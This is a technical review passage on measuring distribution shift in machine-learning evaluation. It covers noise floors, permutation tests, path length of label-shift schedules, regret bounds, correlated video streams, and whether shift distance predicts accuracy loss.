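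Sampling noise can also be much larger than the signal. If a model makes confident predictions on batches of 32 images from ten equally common classes, S_unc averages about 0.2 even with no shift. A steady shift over 100 steps, as in Park and colleagues' linear schedule, contributes less than 0.001 per step. With a second signal near zero, noise alone would set the learning rate at around 0.000015, between two of the fixed rates Park and colleagues tried, 0.00001 and 0.0001. Some of Fed-ADE's small advantage over fixed rates could therefore come from a better average rate, and a run with the learning rate fixed at that average would test this.

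### The noise floor

Any measured distance includes some of this noise, because two finite samples from the same distribution are almost never identical. The average distance between such samples is the noise floor. For total variation between label proportions, it follows from the variance of a count. If class k has a true share q_k, its observed share in a batch of n has variance q_k(1 − q_k)/n, and the difference between two independent batches has twice that variance. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π). Adding up the classes and halving gives

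E[TV] ≈ Σ_k √(q_k(1 − q_k)/(πn))

Two batches of n examples drawn from the same K equally common classes will have an average total variation of about √((K − 1)/(πn)) between their class frequencies. With ten classes and batches of 100, this is √(9/314), or about 0.17, so a measured total variation of 0.17 would not be evidence of a shift.

The next table compares this floor with the average measurement under a mild shift, in which five of the ten classes rise from 10% to 11% and the other five fall to 9%. The true total variation for this shift is 0.05.

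| Examples per batch | No shift | True distance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 0.169 | 0.174 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Subtracting the floor does not recover the true distance. With batches of 1,000, it would leave 0.014. For a large shift, such as from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the average measurement is already close to the true distance with 100 examples, and subtracting the floor would make it less accurate.

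More categories raise the floor. With 200 equally common classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, two batches of 100 from the same distribution differ by about 0.67 on average. Ten measurements sorted into five bins each have almost 10 million possible combinations, so two batches of 10,000 may share almost none, and their total variation will be close to 1 whether or not the distribution has shifted. The Wasserstein distance also has a floor, which in d dimensions typically falls in proportion to n^(−1/d) for batches of size n, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data.

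A permutation test estimates the floor without a formula and works for any of these distances. The evaluator measures the distance between two batches, then pools their examples, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and measures again. Repeating the shuffle, split and measurement for a total of 999 shuffles shows how large the distance tends to be when the split is arbitrary. If 9 of the 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the original distance, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. For the classifier distance, the evaluator has to retrain the classifier after each shuffle.

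A small p-value is evidence that the batches differ, but it doesn't measure how much. With a million examples per batch, a shift too small to affect any model can be highly statistically significant. Reports should therefore give the distance, the noise floor and the batch sizes. Equal batch sizes are preferable, because otherwise a sequence may appear to drift when only the noise has changed.

Shuffling also assumes that the examples are independent. A hundred frames from one video contain much less information than one frame from each of a hundred videos, and shuffling frames individually would make the floor look too low. The evaluator should shuffle whole videos, or whole patients, instead. Poudel gives a formula for the number of roughly independent blocks in a series that switches between two states. If calm periods in a market last 100 days on average and crises last 25, the formula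 gives only 24 blocks for 5,000 days of data.

Poudel also proves an upper bound on the sampling error of the classifier distance, but it is too loose to use as a noise floor. For the same market, with 1,000 days of each kind and a linear classifier on ten measurements, the bound is about 12, although the distance itself can't exceed 1.

Larger batches lower the floor on the measured distance, but they usually cover more time, which can hide short-term changes. Webb and colleagues measured drift in airline records by day and by week. Flights differed greatly between Friday and Saturday and between Saturday and Sunday, but the first two weeks were nearly identical. A model faces the daily changes if it updates nightly but not if it updates weekly.

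### Distances along the Seq-to-Final sequences

Ji and colleagues deal with the noise floor by dividing by it. They reduce the images to at most 100 principal components, fitted to the training images from every step, and measure the Wasserstein distance W between training images from step t and test images from the final step, T. They then divide by the distance between training and test images that both come from the final step:

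R_t = W(train_t, test_T) / W(train_T, test_T)

A ratio of 1 means that the images from step t are no further from the final test images than new images from the same distribution would be. The table gives the ratios for P(X).

| Sequence | Start to final | Step 1 to final | Step 2 to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, flip, rotation | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Rotation, noise, flip | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
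| Label-dependent rotations | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Red tints | 1.54 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Sub-population changes | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first sequence, which begins by corrupting the images with noise, the ratio stays at 1.69 until the end because only the last step, the rotation, moves the images noticeably. In the second, the rotation comes first and no later step moves the images noticeably. Both sequences start and end with the same kinds of images, so their values in the first column should be the same. The gap between 1.69 and 1.65 probably comes from the random choice of images and from the principal components, which depend on how many of the steps contain rotated images. Differences of a few hundredths between sequences therefore mean little.

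Flipping the labels does not change P(X), so to detect the flip, Ji and colleagues also measure the distance within each class and average the results. In the second sequence, the resulting Wasserstein ratio is 1.13 and 1.12 for the two steps before the flip. The flip gives every image a different label, so the total variation distance between the joint distributions P(X,Y) before and after it would be 1, the maximum. But the Wasserstein ratio hardly changes, because planes and trucks look much alike when reduced to principal components.

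By this measure, rotating an image by 90° moves it less than rotating it by 30°, which seems backwards. Images at 90° are 1.12 from the unrotated start but 1.55 from images at 30°, which are only 60° away. In the second sequence, which ends at 30°, the distance from start to end is 1.65. The denominators differ between sequences, so 1.65 and 1.12 are only roughly comparable. The black corners cause this result, because they take up about 15% of the frame at 30° or 60° but disappear at 90°. Pixel by pixel, an upright photograph is more like one on its side than either is like one with black corners.

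Sub-population changes have ratios of about 1.0 both overall and within classes, even though the sequence replaces every original type of object. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because the pictures have similar colours and backgrounds. The noise floor may also mask part of the change. When a shift moves every image by the same vector v, the squared W_2 distance is, on average, the squared floor plus ‖v‖². The size of the movement as a multiple of the floor is then √(R² − 1), where R is the ratio of the measured distance to the floor. For the red tints, which move nearly every image in the same direction, this gives 0.41, 0.80 and 1.17, close to the 1:2:3 proportions of the tints themselves. The raw ratios of 1.08, 1.28 and 1.54 do not show these proportions. By the same formula, a movement of up to a tenth of the floor could produce a ratio that rounds to 1.00.

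That calculation assumes the standard W_2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance between matched points. The formula that Ji and colleagues print leaves out the square inside the root:

Printed: √(min_T Σ_ij T_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖)

Standard: √(min_T Σ_ij T_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²)

The printed version is the square root of W_1, which compresses large ratios, so a ratio of 1.69 would mean that the images were 1.69² = 2.86 times as far apart in W_1 as two samples from the same distribution. The printed conditions on T are also wrong, because they make every row and every column add up to 1, which is impossible when the two batches have different sizes. Both errors may be only in the write-up, since the software library that Ji and colleagues name uses squared distances by default, with weights that add up to 1. The order of the steps within a row would be much the same either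 way, but a comparison with W_2 distances from another study would be unsafe until the code has been checked.

For the yearbook portraits, the ratio to the 2000s falls from 1.77 for the 1950s to 1.62 for the 1960s, 1.31 for the 1970s, 1.26 for the 1980s and 1.13 for the 1990s, so portraits become steadily more like recent ones. The earlier decades break the pattern, with 1.61 for the 1940s and 1.40 for the 1930s. Ji and colleagues assume that periods closer in time have more similar distributions, with some exceptions, and the 1930s are a large exception. Pixel distances may reflect lighting, backgrounds and print quality as much as hairstyles, so the 1930s portraits may not resemble recent ones in ways that help a classifier.

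All these distances are measured to the final period, so they barely constrain the distances between neighbouring decades. By the triangle inequality, the 1950s and 1960s could be anywhere from 0.15 to 3.39 apart on the same scale. The path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive periods, so calculating it requires measuring those distances separately.

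## How do the order and speed of change affect the test?

Two sequences can start and end at the same distributions and still expose a model to very different amounts of change. Suppose the share of a hospital's films that show pneumonia goes from 10% to 30% over 100 steps. In one sequence, it rises by the same amount at every step. In another, it rises to 50%, falls to 10% and then rises to 30%. The drift magnitude between the first and last batches, measured by total variation, is 0.20 in both cases. But the changes along the way add up to 0.20 in the first sequence and 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.00 in the second.

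### Duration, path length and rate

Webb and colleagues define three quantities that describe the journey between times t and u. The duration is u − t. In continuous time, the path length is the limit of the summed distances between neighbouring points as the points get closer together:

PathLen(t,u) = lim_{n→∞} Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} D(t + (k/n)(u−t), t + ((k+1)/n)(u−t))

The average rate is the path length divided by the duration, which is 0.002 per step for the first pneumonia sequence and 0.01 for the second.

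If D is a metric, the path length can't be smaller than the magnitude. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences are unsuitable because, like Fed-ADE's cosine signals, they shrink with the square of a small movement, so dividing a gradual change into smaller steps makes the measured path shorter. With total variation, a steady change between two sets of proportions has the same path length however many steps the evaluator divides it into. With Hellinger distance, the path is slightly longer than the direct distance. For example, a gradual change from all cats to all dogs has a magnitude of 1 and a path length of 1.11.

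### Four schedules for label shift

Like Fed-ADE's client streams, most tests of gradual label shift mix two fixed sets of class proportions, here called v_1 and v_2:

p_t = (1 − a_t) v_1 + a_t v_2

The schedule of the weight a_t sets the order and speed of the change. D now denotes the total variation distance between v_1 and v_2, so each step covers a distance of |a_t − a_{t−1}| D. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used four schedules that later work has borrowed. The table applies them to T = 1,000 rounds with a period of L = 50 and, for the Bernoulli schedule, a 0.98 probability that the weight stays the same from one round to the next.

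| Schedule | Rule for a_t | Path length | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | t/T | D | 0.001D |
| Square | Switches between 1 and 0 every L/2 rounds | 39D | D |
| Sinusoidal | sin(πi/L), where i is the remainder of t divided by L | 40D | 0.06D |
| Bernoulli | Stays the same with probability 0.98, otherwise becomes 1 − a_{t−1} | 20D on average | D |

The square and sinusoidal schedules have almost the same path length, but the square schedule changes in sudden jumps with long pauses between them, while the sinusoidal schedule keeps changing throughout. A report therefore needs to include the largest step as well as the path length.

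It also needs to give the exact rule. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) flips the square schedule every L rounds instead of every L/2, which gives 19D with the same "period" of 50. For the Bernoulli schedule, both papers print 1/√T as the probability of staying, which would make the proportions flip in almost every round. Their stated path length, which grows in proportion to √T, fits only if 1/√T is the probability of switching.

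A Bernoulli stream also varies from one random seed to the next. With these settings, the standard deviation is 4.4 for the number of switches and about 11 percentage points for the share of rounds spent at v_2. Evaluators should run every method on the same streams and report the realised path lengths.

### Which scores depend on the order?

Under pure label shift, a frozen model makes mistakes on each class at a constant rate e_k, so its expected error at step t is

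Error_t = Σ_k p_t(k) e_k

A frozen model's error, averaged over the run, depends only on the average class proportions, so the order and speed of the change make no difference. This fits well with the results of Bai and colleagues on artificial data with three classes, where the frozen model's error was 7.87% with the linear schedule, 7.87% with the square one and 7.79% with the Bernoulli one. The sinusoidal schedule gave 7.34% because its average a_t is 0.64, while the others average about 0.5.

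An oracle's average error depends on how long the stream spends at each mixture, but again not on the order. In these experiments, v_1 has equal shares of every class and v_2 has only one class. An oracle makes no mistakes at v_2, since it can always predict that class. The square schedule spends half its rounds at v_2, while the linear schedule spends most of them at mixtures where some mistakes are unavoidable. A lower error on the square schedule therefore doesn't prove that a model adapted better to it.

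Only the adaptive model's score depends on the order, so the evaluator can shuffle the batches of a finished stream as a control, leaving each batch intact. Shuffling doesn't change the average score of the frozen model or the oracle. For the linear schedule, shuffling raises the expected path length from D to about 333D. If the adaptive model's score changes by more than it varies between random seeds, the order must be responsible.

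### Why online-learning theory uses path length

Online-learning theory measures an adaptive model by its regret, the loss that it suffers beyond some comparison. Let R_t(w) be the expected loss of a model with parameters w on P_t, and let w_t be the parameters in use at round t. The dynamic regret is

Reg_T = Σ_t R_t(w_t) − Σ_t min_w R_t(w)

The second sum comes from an oracle that may use different parameters in every round. The older "static" regret compares the learner with the best single model for the whole run. On a square schedule, even that model does badly, so a learner can have low static regret without adapting.

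Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the expected dynamic regret of their algorithm, ATLAS, which receives no labels after deployment:

E[Reg_T] ≤ C V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

V is the path length of the label proportions, measured by summing absolute differences (twice the total variation). C is a constant that depends on the task but not on V or T. When the proportions barely move, a term in √T dominates. The proof assumes pure label shift, a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and ample labelled data from before deployment.

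Dividing the bound by T shows that the average regret per round is at most C(V/T)^(1/3), where V/T is the average rate of drift. This bound doubles if the data change eight times as fast, and halves if the same change is spread over eight times as many rounds. For the schedules in the table, the sinusoidal bound is about 3.4 times the linear one.

This is an upper bound, so a particular stream may be much easier than it implies. But Baby and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better dependence on V and T, apart from logarithmic factors. The drift magnitude could not replace V in this bound, because it is zero for any stream that returns to its starting point, even if the learner had to adapt many times along the way.

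### How much history should a model use?

The cube root comes from a compromise between noise and staleness. Suppose a clinic receives ten labelled films per batch and estimates the current share of pneumonia by averaging the last w batches. A longer history reduces the noise but includes older, less relevant batches. If the share is near 50% and moves by v per batch, the mean squared error is about

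0.025/w + [v(w + 1)/2]²

When the share moves by 0.1 percentage points per batch, the best history length is about 37 batches, and the typical error is 3.2 points. At 0.8 points per batch, the best length is about nine batches, and the typical error is 6.6 points. When the share moves eight times as fast, the clinic should therefore use about a quarter as much history and expect about twice the error, which matches the bound.

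After a sudden jump, the best data to use is everything since the jump, but the model isn't given the time of the jump. Baby and colleagues handle this with FLH-FTL, an algorithm that starts a new running average of the estimated label proportions at every round and gives the most weight to the averages that have best predicted recent estimates. After a jump, the averages that started before it predict badly, so they get little weight. The algorithm then adjusts the original classifier's outputs to match the resulting label proportions.

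ATLAS runs several copies of the model with different step sizes (nine for a run of 10,000 rounds) and gives more weight to the copies with lower estimated losses. This lets it adjust to the speed of change, because with larger steps, older data loses its influence on the model sooner. Bai and colleagues tested this on 11 days of phone-sensor records of people doing activities such as walking, cycling and driving. They varied the speed of change by sampling the records at different frequencies, and ATLAS-ADA, an extension of ATLAS, shifted its weight to larger steps as the speed rose.

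### Different schedules favour different methods

The next table gives average error on the artificial data, with 100 unlabelled examples in each of 10,000 rounds. The two averaging methods estimate the current label proportions from past rounds and reweight the classifier's outputs. "Single step size" is the gradient method that ATLAS builds on.

| Method | Linear | Square | Sinusoidal | Bernoulli |
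|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.87% | 7.87% | 7.34% | 7.79% |
| Average of all past rounds | 4.70% | 6.50% | 6.36% | 6.60% |
| Average of last 100 rounds | 5.27% | 6.52% | 6.36% | 6.60% |
| Single step size | 5.35% | 6.17% | 6.37% | 5.46% |
| ATLAS | 5.44% | 4.27% | 5.75% | 4.04% |

ATLAS had the lowest error on the three fast schedules and the highest of the four adaptive methods on the linear one. The pattern was similar on six real datasets with simulated label shift. ATLAS beat the method with a single step size on all six datasets under the square and Bernoulli schedules and on none under the linear schedule, while results under the sinusoidal schedule were mixed. An evaluator who ran only the linear schedule would conclude that ATLAS's added complexity did not help.

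ATLAS also had a higher error on the slow linear schedule than on the square one, probably because the linear schedule has a higher achievable error. The regret bounds suggest the opposite result.

The two averaging methods are almost identical on the fast schedules because 100 rounds probably cover at least one full cycle, so both estimate the long-run average. On the linear schedule, the longer average did better, even though by the end of the run it lags the true proportions by half of the total change, while the 100-round average lags by only about 0.5%. The longer average may have done better because it corrected the classifier less strongly. But on all six real datasets, the shorter average had the lower error with this schedule, as expected.

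A model can also do well on a regular schedule by learning its pattern. Bai and colleagues gave ATLAS-ADA several ways to predict the next round's proportions from earlier ones. A predictor that looks for repeating cycles cut the error on the square schedule from 4.27% to 3.39%, but raised it on the Bernoulli schedule from 4.04% to 4.26%. A method that does well on a square schedule may therefore have learned when the next jump is due, which wouldn't help it with an irregular change. Testing on both schedules separates the ability to predict regular changes from the ability to adapt to irregular ones.

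Baby and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 rounds of ten examples. With the Bernoulli schedule, FLH-FTL had an error of 5.4% on the artificial data, compared with 6.5% for the simple average of all past rounds and 8.0% for ATLAS. It also beat the simple average by 0.1 to 1 point on all five real datasets they also report. With the sinusoidal schedule, FLH-FTL's advantage over the simple average nearly disappeared. Its error was 5.4% on the artificial data, compared with 5.7% for the simple average, and the two were within 0.1 points on the real datasets.

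A model gains less from tracking a_t under the sinusoidal schedule than under the Bernoulli schedule. Always guessing the average of a_t gives a mean squared error of 0.09 with the sinusoidal schedule and 0.25 with the Bernoulli one. The sinusoidal schedule also never keeps the mixture constant long enough for a model to collect many examples of it.

On CIFAR-10 with the Bernoulli schedule, Bai and colleagues report a lower error for ATLAS than for the average of all past rounds (15.0% against 17.1%), while Baby and colleagues report a higher one (13% against 11%). The runs differ in length and in the underlying classifier, but the most likely cause is the amount of held-out labelled data. ATLAS retrains part of the classifier on labelled data held out from the original training, and Baby and colleagues held out only 2% of the initial data for this in their main tests. They found that the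 competing methods improved with more held-out data. The ranking of methods at a given speed of change therefore holds only for a particular amount of held-out data.

### Noise accumulates along the path

The path lengths above come from the schedule. Measuring path length from the data is much harder, because every step adds a noise floor and the floors can't cancel out. For ten equally common classes and batches of 100, the floor is about 0.17 per step. A stream of 1,000 such batches with no shift would have a measured path length of about 169, while the sinusoidal schedule with ten classes and D = 0.9 has a true path length of 36.

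Dividing the same examples into more batches makes this worse because there are more steps to add up and each one is noisier. The table shows the expected result for 100,000 examples from a single unchanging distribution.

| Batches | Examples per batch | Measured path length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 169 |

Without labels, the noise is larger still. Bai et al. and Baby et al. both estimate the label proportions by correcting the classifier's predictions for its known error rates. If a two-class classifier is right 80% of the time on each class, this correction multiplies the noise in the estimate by about 1.7. At 60% accuracy, it multiplies the noise by 5. Baby et al. point out that the total squared error of these round-by-round estimates grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so their algorithm averages over periods of slow change.

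For a constructed sequence, the best remedy is to calculate the path length from the known proportions. Webb and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it directly for many real streams, because there is rarely enough data to estimate the distribution at every point in time.

When the evaluator has only the data, merging neighbouring batches reduces the noise. But if each merged batch covers one full cycle of the square schedule, all of them have the same proportions and the measured path length is close to zero. Repeating the measurement with several batch sizes helps. Halving the batch size multiplies the path length from pure noise by about 2.8, while real movement that the batches already resolve adds the same amount as before. A permutation test on each pair of neighbouring batches gives a noise floor for that pair, and the evaluator can add these up along the path.

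### When neighbouring examples resemble each other

These calculations don't hold for video, where neighbouring frames are not independent and a batch may contain only a few different objects. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD) to test adaptation on such streams.

Alhuwaider and colleagues started from a collection of videos in which annotators had marked the position of a moving object. They cropped every fifth frame to a square around the object, slightly larger than the object. The series of pictures of one object is called a tracklet. The resulting dataset, ITD, has over 220,000 pictures of more than 23,000 objects in 21 classes, so an average tracklet has fewer than ten pictures. To create a covariate shift, they applied corruptions from ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one type per stream.

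With their batch size of 64, a stream of whole tracklets would have about seven objects per batch. If the classes were equally common, those seven objects would cover about six of the 21 classes, while 64 different objects would cover 20. The total variation between the labels of neighbouring batches would average about 0.74 instead of 0.3, even though the stream as a whole isn't changing. Correlation therefore inflates a measured path length, just as a small batch does.

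The benchmark has three settings. The first uses one frame from each tracklet, in random order. The second uses whole tracklets in random order. The third also makes tracklets of the same class arrive in bursts, using a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.0001. The table gives the average error of a small image classifier with three adaptation methods.

| Method | Single frames | Whole tracklets | Tracklets in bursts |
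|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| RoTTA | 53.4% | 51.3% | 79.3% |

All three methods improved on the frozen model's 62.4% error on single frames. With whole tracklets, Tent and SHOT-IM did about as badly as random guessing, which gives an error of about 95% with 21 classes. SHOT-IM trains the model to be confident about each picture while spreading its predictions across the classes. Spreading predictions is reasonable for a varied batch but harmful when many of the pictures show the same object. Alhuwaider and colleagues attribute both failures to the biased statistics of such batches.

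RoTTA was designed for correlated streams. It keeps a class-balanced memory of past examples and adapts to those instead of the latest batch alone. It coped with tracklets in random order but not with bursts, probably because its memory starts empty and some classes arrive very late. *ADVMEM* fills the memory in advance with artificial images, making each one by altering random noise until the model assigns it to a chosen class. With tracklets in random order, this reduced the error of a memory-equipped version of SHOT-IM from 93.4% to 48.9%. With bursts, it reduced RoTTA's error only from 79.3% to 75.5%.

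Even that score is 13 points worse than the frozen model's on single frames. Alhuwaider and colleagues don't report the frozen model's error on whole tracklets, but it should be similar, because the order of the pictures can't affect a frozen model. The only difference is that longer tracklets count for more. By this comparison, every method did much worse than the frozen model when the classes came in bursts.

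A smaller experiment separates the effect of similar images from that of similar labels. Alhuwaider and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10-C streams in which neighbouring examples tend to share a label. In the second, they also duplicated images within each batch to imitate a video clip. The frozen model's error was 44.1% on both streams. RoTTA's error rose from 27.6%, well below the frozen model's, to 66.8%, well above it. Tent was already worse than the frozen model on the first stream, at 75.3%, and rose to 85.1% on the second. Measuring only label proportions would miss much of this difficulty.

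The main comparison on ITD also changes the length of the test. If each stream uses the whole test set, the single-frame setting has about 4,600 pictures (72 batches) and the tracklet settings have about 44,000 (nearly 700 batches). A method that degrades slowly would have about ten times as many updates in which to fail in the tracklet settings. Running the same 44,000 pictures twice, once as tracklets and once fully shuffled, would isolate the effect of correlation.

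## Does a larger measured distance mean a harder test?

Measuring the distance between two batches requires no labels, so it would be useful if that distance predicted how much accuracy a model loses. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlations between the two. A dynamic graph is a network whose links appear over time, such as emails between employees or votes that two countries share. The paper's models predict which links will appear next.

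Zhang, Zhao and colleagues split nine datasets by date and measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the training and test periods, using features from a trained DyGFormer, one of the three models they were testing. They compared this distance with each model's average precision in the test period, which is high when the model ranks real links above false ones. The correlations ranged from −0.81 to −0.93, so a larger distance went with lower precision.

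These scores don't show how much performance dropped, because there is no score on data from the training period to compare them with. A dataset that was always difficult therefore looks the same as one that became difficult. The three lowest-scoring datasets for DyGFormer record trade between countries, votes at the United Nations and bills sponsored in the US Senate. These three have between 12 and 72 time steps each, while the Wikipedia dataset has over 150,000, so they differ from the online datasets in much more than the amount of drift.

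Published results on link prediction can be used to check whether a larger measured distance means a harder test. To test a link predictor, the evaluator mixes real links with false ones, which are pairs that did not interact at the time being tested. The false links can be random pairs or pairs that interacted in the past. Switching between these two kinds changes the difficulty but not the dates or the real links.

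| Dataset | MMD | DyGFormer, random pairs | DyGFormer, past pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.257 | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Wikipedia | 0.271 | 98.8% | 82.2% |
| UCI messages | 0.340 | 95.5% | 82.2% |
| Online courses | 0.355 | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| Canadian parliament | 0.372 | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Enron emails | 0.457 | 91.3% | 75.6% |
| UN trade | 0.476 | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| US Senate | 0.697 | 71.1% | 85.3% |
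| UN votes | 0.752 | 55.6% | 60.8% |

With random pairs, the correlation with the published distances is −0.89 for DyGFormer, −0.81 for TIDFormer and −0.83 for TCL. With past pairs, it is −0.50, −0.69 and −0.54. A correlation across nine points has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so only TIDFormer's is significant with past pairs.

How hard a test is also depends on the model. The test data for Enron and UN trade are almost the same distance from their training periods, yet DyGFormer scores 25 points lower on UN trade. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then built a model with a different attention mechanism, the part of the network that decides how much weight to give each past event. It scored about 99% on both datasets, so the shift did not make a low score on UN trade inevitable.

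### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found no support within datasets for the idea that a larger measured distance means a harder test. They used two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training. Each model reads the last 512 measurements from a road sensor and predicts the next 12. The METR-LA and PEMS-BAY datasets contain speeds recorded every five minutes, while LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts recorded every 15 minutes.

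For each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group from another location. They measured each shift with the Wasserstein distance W_1, the difference in means, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The table gives W_1 (in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for the third) and the change in mean absolute error.

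| Dataset | Shifted data | W_1 | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
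| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Only two of the nine shifts raised the error. On LargeST-SD, weekends were the closest to the reference data but raised the error the most, while off-peak hours were the furthest away and lowered it by about a third.

To combine the datasets, Bishi and colleagues divided each distance by the largest one in its dataset and averaged the two models' results. The rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). It was −0.25 for the KS statistic and −0.41 for the difference in means, and neither was significant.

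The negative sign comes mostly from the off-peak hours, which have the largest distance in every dataset and are easier to predict. Without them, the correlation over the remaining six settings is +0.14. Bishi and colleagues dealt with difficulty more directly by comparing each model with a simple forecast, the historical average. A model's skill is

skill = 1 − (model's error / historical average's error)

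Replacing the change in error with the loss of skill gave a correlation of +0.02 (p = 0.98). This adjustment makes the weekend failure on LargeST-SD look worse. From the reported figures, the historical average's error fell from about 31 vehicles on weekdays to 21.6 at weekends, while Chronos-2's rose from about 20 to 26.1, so Chronos-2's skill dropped from about 0.35 to −0.21. On METR-LA's other sensors, the historical average lost more accuracy than the two models did, so that shift no longer counts as a failure.

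Nine settings are too few to rule out a useful relationship. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of +0.02 runs from −0.65 to +0.68, and the true uncertainty is larger because each dataset supplies three of the settings. Some individual results are also uncertain. When Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days, the interval for TimesFM's 8.4% rise ran from −2% to 20%, although the interval for Chronos-2 (13% to 45%) excluded zero. When they grouped the sensors differently, the result for LargeST-SD's other sensors changed sign.

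The choice of error measure also affects which shifts count as harmless. In LargeST-SD's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its error relative to the amount of traffic rose by 63%, so a road operator who cares about percentage errors would not call the shift harmless. With the relative measure, the correlation across all settings was −0.12.

### Why a large distance can do no harm

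Bishi and colleagues prove that distance and error can separate completely for a forecaster that standardises its input. Let x be the recent measurements, with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), and let g be the network that works on the standardised values. The forecast is

f(x) = s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + m(x)

Now add a constant b to the whole series. The mean becomes m(x) + b and the standard deviation stays the same, so the input to g does not change. Therefore

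f(x + b) = s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + m(x) + b = f(x) + b

The true future value y also becomes y + b, so the error is exactly what it was before:

|(y + b) − f(x + b)| = |y − f(x)|

For single measurements, W_1 is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. Adding b moves every quantile by b. With F^(−1)(u) for the quantile at u, this gives

W_1 = ∫_0^1 |F^(−1)(u) + b − F^(−1)(u)| du = |b|

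Adding 1,000 vehicles to every count would therefore produce a distance of 1,000 but no extra error. Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. A shift of 1,000 changed Chronos-2's error by 0.78%, which they attributed to rounding in its number format, and hardly changed TimesFM's error.

Multiplying the series by a positive number a multiplies the forecast, the true value and the absolute error by a. Halving the traffic therefore halves the absolute error but creates a large distance. Distance and absolute error can then be negatively correlated even if the model predicts the traffic pattern equally well.

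The proof assumes that the constant applies to both past and future measurements. That is plausible for a new sensor on a busier road, but not for most of the comparisons over time. The 512 measurements cover about 43 hours in the speed datasets and 128 hours in LargeST-SD, so the history for an off-peak forecast includes peak hours. Standardising the window cannot remove a difference in level between its past and its future.

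Measuring distances on standardised windows did not restore the relationship, so standardisation is not the whole explanation. Over the 18 combinations of model and setting, the correlation was −0.56 for W_1 and −0.44 for the KS statistic, compared with −0.51 and −0.24 on the raw measurements.

One likely reason is that all three measures ignore the order of the readings. If the morning rush moves from 8 a.m. to noon and every other reading stays the same, W_1 is zero because the day contains the same set of readings. A model that expects the rush at 8 a.m. will be wrong at both times. The weekend failure on LargeST-SD fits this account. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. A 128-hour history on a Saturday contains the preceding weekdays but no earlier weekend, whereas on a Sunday it includes Saturday.

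### What a distance can guarantee

A small enough distance does guarantee that a classifier's accuracy will change little. Let M be the set of all pairs (x,y) that a frozen classifier gets wrong. Its error rate on a distribution P is the probability of that set, P(M), so the change in error between P and Q is

Q(M) − P(M)

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set at all. It follows that

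|Q(M) − P(M)| ≤ TV(P,Q)

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result in *When to Trust a PFN*, but give twice the total variation as the limit. The factor of two is unnecessary, because any probability that a shift adds in one place must be removed from another. They are still right that a shift harms a classifier only by moving probability into the region where it makes mistakes, while the distance counts movement everywhere.

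Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of one class and 30% of another, and the two classes start out equally common. Its error rate is 17.5%. The error rate falls to 7.5% if the easier class grows to 90% of the data, and rises to 27.5% if the harder class grows to 90% instead. In both cases, the total variation distance from the original class proportions is 0.40.

The guarantee applies to the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so the distance between the input distributions is enough only under covariate shift. The guarantee is also of little practical use for photographs, because the total variation distance between two distributions of photographs is usually close to 1. Other distances give no such guarantee unless the evaluator makes further assumptions about the model.

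### Hospital images and tables of data

Real examples also show that distance and harm are separate. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a pretrained model that identifies tumours in microscope images of tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied the reference images, and two with other scanners supplied the shifted ones. Guan and Zhou measured four distances on the model's image features.

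At both hospitals, MMD and Wasserstein distance were about 25 times as large as for batches of reference images, and a classifier could easily tell the new images from the reference images. Yet the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to the spread of the data, was larger at the hospital where AUC rose (about 270 times the reference value) than at the one where it fell (about 130 times).

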